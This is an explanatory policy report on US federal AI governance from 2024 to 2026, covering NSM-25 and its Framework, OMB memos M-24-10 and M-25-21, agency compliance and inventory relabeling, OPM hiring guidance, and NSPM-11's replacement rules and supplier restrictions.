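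Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had also worked at the council, wanted officials from several agencies to review high-impact operations together, as they reportedly do for targeted killings. She noted that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. The Framework partly fills this gap by requiring civil liberties officers to describe every waiver in the reports they already send to congressional committees under a 2007 law. Patel was not confident that this would reveal much, since such reports had often been "sanitized" and short on detail.

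The case for the Framework starts from the need for secrecy, since publishing a list of counterterrorism tools could show suspects how to avoid them. In NSM-25, the White House (2024) asked for rules as transparent as practicable while protecting classified information. NSM-25 also left officials' existing powers in place, so inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, could still investigate, and Congress could still hold hearings and demand documents. The Privacy Act and the executive order that governs intelligence collection also continued to apply.

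Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a Pentagon job working on AI, also defended the rules. He told Breaking Defense (2024) that NSM-25 let agencies adopt AI quickly where testing showed it was safe.

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the inventory, but it doesn't rule out outside review, because inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees already handle classified material. Patel suggested the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body already examining national security AI, as a possible model for such reviews or a body to conduct them. The existing watchdogs could investigate a harmful system, but the Framework did not require any of them to examine one before an agency used it. The critics seem right about that gap, even if they sometimes understated the checks that remained.

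M-24-10 relied heavily on self-policing too. Agencies evaluated their own systems and granted their own waivers, and OMB received reports but did not have to approve them. But the memo also created a public record that journalists, researchers and affected people could use to question an agency's decisions.

### Evidence that agencies complied

The clearest evidence is *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community. ODNI's director, Avril Haines, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before President Biden left office. It requires the community's Chief AI Officer to create a common risk management framework that includes at least the National Security Framework's use restrictions and safeguards. Each intelligence agency must assess the impact of its AI, audit it periodically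 and keep an inventory of restricted uses and waivers.

Agencies must report waivers to the community's Chief AI Officer within three days, and that officer shares them with ODNI's civil liberties officer. The directive also goes beyond the Framework, for example by requiring agencies to record each AI model in a central registry and to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced intelligence data, unless security considerations prevent it. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect President Trump's executive orders, but the amended text still requires the Framework's practices.

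The Department of Homeland Security issued its own AI directive in January 2025. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* described it as a department-wide policy that bans certain uses, and CDO Magazine reported that it also covered national security systems and the department's intelligence offices. The banned uses include "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance and any use that law or department policy already forbids, so at least part of the list adds little to existing rules.

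The Pentagon had more left to do. An official there told DefenseScoop (2024) that the department was organizing work on 66 actions from NSM-25, its classified annex and the Framework. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported that the department was still developing guidance on the safeguards in both sets of rules. It also reported no waivers under M-24-10, but did not cover waivers for national security systems.

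These documents show that agencies were writing rules, which is weaker evidence than records of completed assessments or tests. A limited search found no published count of waivers under the Framework, and no department list labeled as added categories. At least one yearly count should have been due before NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. The search may have missed published counts, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether waivers were rare or routine.

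## What happened to the two sets of rules after January 2025?

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with a memo that kept most of its safeguards but made it easier for agencies to decide that a use did not need them. The administration left the national security rules in place until June 2026, then rescinded them and ordered a new policy within 90 days.

### How OMB rewrote its memo

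Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance," according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

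M-25-21 merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on privacy, health, infrastructure and sensitive government assets, and on access to things like jobs, credit, housing and government services.

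The memo lists 15 categories of use presumed to be high-impact, including policing, immigration, medical care and federal employment. Brookings noticed that the list omits M-24-10's entries on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent. The entries on education, child custody and inferring emotions are also gone, though the general definition of high-impact still mentions education.

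The change in the presumption's wording probably matters more than these omissions. M-24-10 presumed that a listed use was high-risk if AI controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome. M-25-21 applies its presumption only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, which its general definition already requires. If a caseworker looks at an AI fraud score and a paper file before cutting off someone's benefits, the score's influence on the outcome could trigger the presumption under M-24-10, but under M-25-21 the agency can argue that the file was the real basis for the decision.

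Agencies can also rebut the presumption more easily. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do this, but under M-25-21 another official can if they notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons where law and policy allow.

OMB kept most of the minimum practices, including testing, impact assessments, and human oversight. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Waivers work much as before.

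But OMB dropped the requirements that agencies tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and let them choose a human alternative. The traveler whom a face-matching program wrongly flags at the border should still get a human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate," but she might never learn that there was an AI error to appeal.

OMB did not change the boundary between its rules and those for national security systems (NSS). M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of an NSS, and it refers agencies to other policies for those systems, including Directive 3000.09. It does not name NSM-25 or the Framework, although both were in force. Intelligence agencies remained exempt from the safeguards even for their systems that were not NSS.

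Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to apply the practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. This gave any agency that had missed M-24-10's deadline of December 1, 2024 another 16 months.

### How agencies complied

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classified 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A year earlier, they had placed 351 uses, or 16.5 percent, in the two classes M-24-10 defined. The totals exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

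Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged as high-risk in 2024, 85 percent kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a high-risk label.

In the inventories that agencies began publishing in January 2026, more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact AI uses lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies still had time to fill the gaps before the April deadline.

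FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found uneven compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updates.

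FedScoop found hardly any waivers. That could mean the safeguards were manageable, but agencies also had little need for waivers when they could avoid the same requirements by relabeling a use.

Homeland Security, which was under a partial government shutdown when the deadline passed, updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes that show how much the reporting of safeguards depends on a tool's label. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity-checking tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the tool's earlier entries on safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate reader back to pilot status and also deleted its safeguard entries, even though the tool had been operational since September 2025.

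Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, so a completed field shows only that an agency says it did the work. Safeguards may still be in place after a field is deleted, but outsiders lose the ability to check, which was much of the reason for publishing the inventories.

### A narrow reading for hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that many hiring tools did not need the safeguards. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) identifies four uses as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting evaluations of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring. OPM consulted OMB, but the guidance is not an OMB ruling, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

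The advice on evaluating applicants is the most contentious, because M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. To determine whether a tool is high-impact, OPM asks what actually justifies the decision. If AI summarizes a résumé and an official independently reviews the underlying record before deciding, the official's review justifies the decision. If officials routinely approve the AI's conclusions without checking the record, OPM considers the tool high-impact, even though a human signs the decision.

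This distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain in a busy personnel office. OPM wants AI to help cut the average time to hire to 80 days. Officials save less time if they reread every application, but the safeguards apply again if they rely on the summaries instead. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

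Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether AI is part of a decision-making process rather than whether it is a principal basis for the result. She told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this is much easier to determine. Her test would cover more harmless tools, but it would give agencies less room to argue about which tools are covered.

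### The Framework's last year

NSM-25 and the Framework meanwhile stayed in force. Departments had until late April 2025 to issue their guidance under the Framework, about three weeks after OMB withdrew M-24-10. This created a small uncertainty, because the Framework presumed that certain activities listed in the withdrawn memo's Appendix I were high-impact.

A department could keep using M-24-10's appendix or switch to M-25-21's list. Only the appendix included copying someone's voice without consent, so the choice could affect whether the presumption applied to a voice-cloning tool. The Framework's scope clause mentioned M-24-10's "successor policies," which gives some support to using the new list.

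### What NSPM-11 ordered

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. The White House organized its policy into four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced AI models broadly available to national security staff "without delay."
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize it or build their own where security or the mission requires.
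- **Assurance:** they must test AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping its use lawful.

The accountability section of NSPM-11 prohibits agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." The surveillance ban adds little to existing law because it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorized. The speech ban is broader in one respect than the Framework's, which covered only unlawful suppression of speech. NSPM-11 does not define "ideological bias."

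These rules apply to the "national security enterprise," meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other agencies that use national security systems or otherwise serve a national security role. The Framework's scope depended on the type of system. Because the new definition is based on the agency instead, the new bans could apply to AI in an ordinary Pentagon personnel system, which the Framework left to OMB.

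NSPM-11 also restricts suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for national security needs and must report them to the White House within 30 days.

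The supplier rules followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI and declared the company a "supply chain risk," which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that, as of September, the dispute was in federal court and many agencies were still using Claude in some capacity.

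### The fate of the nine prohibitions

NSPM-11 immediately rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." It does not name the Framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it because the Framework was NSM-25's companion document. It is less clear whether the phrase covers departments' own rules. NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that existing departmental rules could remain in place until then.

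At least one department, Homeland Security, has kept some bans of its own. Its AI directive, revised in September 2026, still prohibits improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of people's emotions or future behavior. But FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's Chief AI Officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, but that policy no longer includes the Framework, whose prohibitions no agency could waive.

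The table compares each of the Framework's prohibitions with NSPM-11 and with other rules that may still limit the same conduct.

| Prohibited in 2024 | NSPM-11 | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Bans surveillance that is unauthorized or unlawful | The Constitution; Homeland Security's ban on improper large-scale monitoring |
| Unlawfully suppressing speech or the right to a lawyer | Bans censoring free speech; no mention of lawyers | The Constitution |
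| Unlawful discrimination | No specific ban, but AI use must respect constitutional protections | The Constitution and civil rights law |
| Inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason | No mention | Homeland Security's ban on improper predictions of emotions |
| Inferring traits such as religion or race from biometrics alone | No mention | M-25-21 lists biometric identification, but not this kind of inference |
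| Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight | A general duty to test AI, with no rule on these estimates | The law of war still governs strikes |
| Making final immigration decisions | No mention | M-25-21 presumes that immigration risk assessments in ordinary systems are high-impact, but does not ban AI decisions |
| Circulating AI-only intelligence reports without a warning | No mention | The intelligence community's 2025 directive requires a notice, with a security exception |
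| Removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions | No mention | Separate rules on nuclear command may still require human involvement |

The rescission changed more where the Framework had set new limits than where it had only repeated existing law, as with unlawful discrimination. Agencies can no longer check a government-wide list to find out whether AI may make the final decision on an asylum claim or guess a person's religion from a face scan. They have to work out what other laws and their own policies allow.

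### The replacements due in September

NSPM-11 required three documents by September 3, 2026. One was a policy on AI in national security systems from OMB and CNSS, the interagency committee that NSPM-12 re-established that June. This gave OMB a role that Executive Order 14110 had denied it. The policy had to include implementation and reporting requirements and, "to the extent appropriate," be as consistent as possible with M-25-21 and other rules for ordinary systems.

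A policy modeled closely on M-25-21 would bring back testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. It would not bring back the nine prohibitions, because M-25-21 has no list of banned uses. The White House had required the Framework to be public, but NSPM-11 does not require this policy to be public. If no text appears, that would not mean OMB and CNSS had missed the deadline. The same is true of the second document, a classified annex.

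The third was an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. A limited news search found no report of a revised version, though the Pentagon may have issued one. NSPM-11 requires the update to respect the chain of command but does not mention the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment," so the Pentagon is free to keep, clarify or drop that standard.

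The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Tan argued for a more limited revision of the directive's definitions (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had defended NSM-25, thought an update made sense given the pace of technical change.

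### Three readings of NSPM-11

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the Framework's prohibited uses, high-impact categories and minimum practices. This is true of the unclassified text, but the short critique does not mention the policy that OMB and CNSS had to write.

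EPIC also worried that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens," since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The wording is too narrow, but the ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens. A presidential memorandum also cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights. The danger is that an agency writing new guidance might copy the narrower phrase.

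NSPM-11 puts more weight on speed than NSM-25 did. Michael Klare, who compared it instead with Trump's earlier support for rapid, lightly regulated AI development, saw a more cautious turn. He pointed to its testing requirements, surveillance ban and power to end contracts. The testing requirements were less of a departure than he suggested, because in 2025 M-25-21 had already required civilian agencies to test high-impact AI. The contract power mainly restrains companies.

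Horowitz found more continuity than change. In his joint piece with Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, he argued that NSPM-11 keeps the principle that commanders and other humans are responsible for how the government uses AI. It does, but the Framework had also listed things those people could not authorize. Horowitz doubted whether readers would trust this White House to carry out the policy, and urged Congress to keep watching how agencies used AI for national security. Nguyen wanted Congress to go further and write the surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules into law, so that the executive branch would not decide alone what was lawful.
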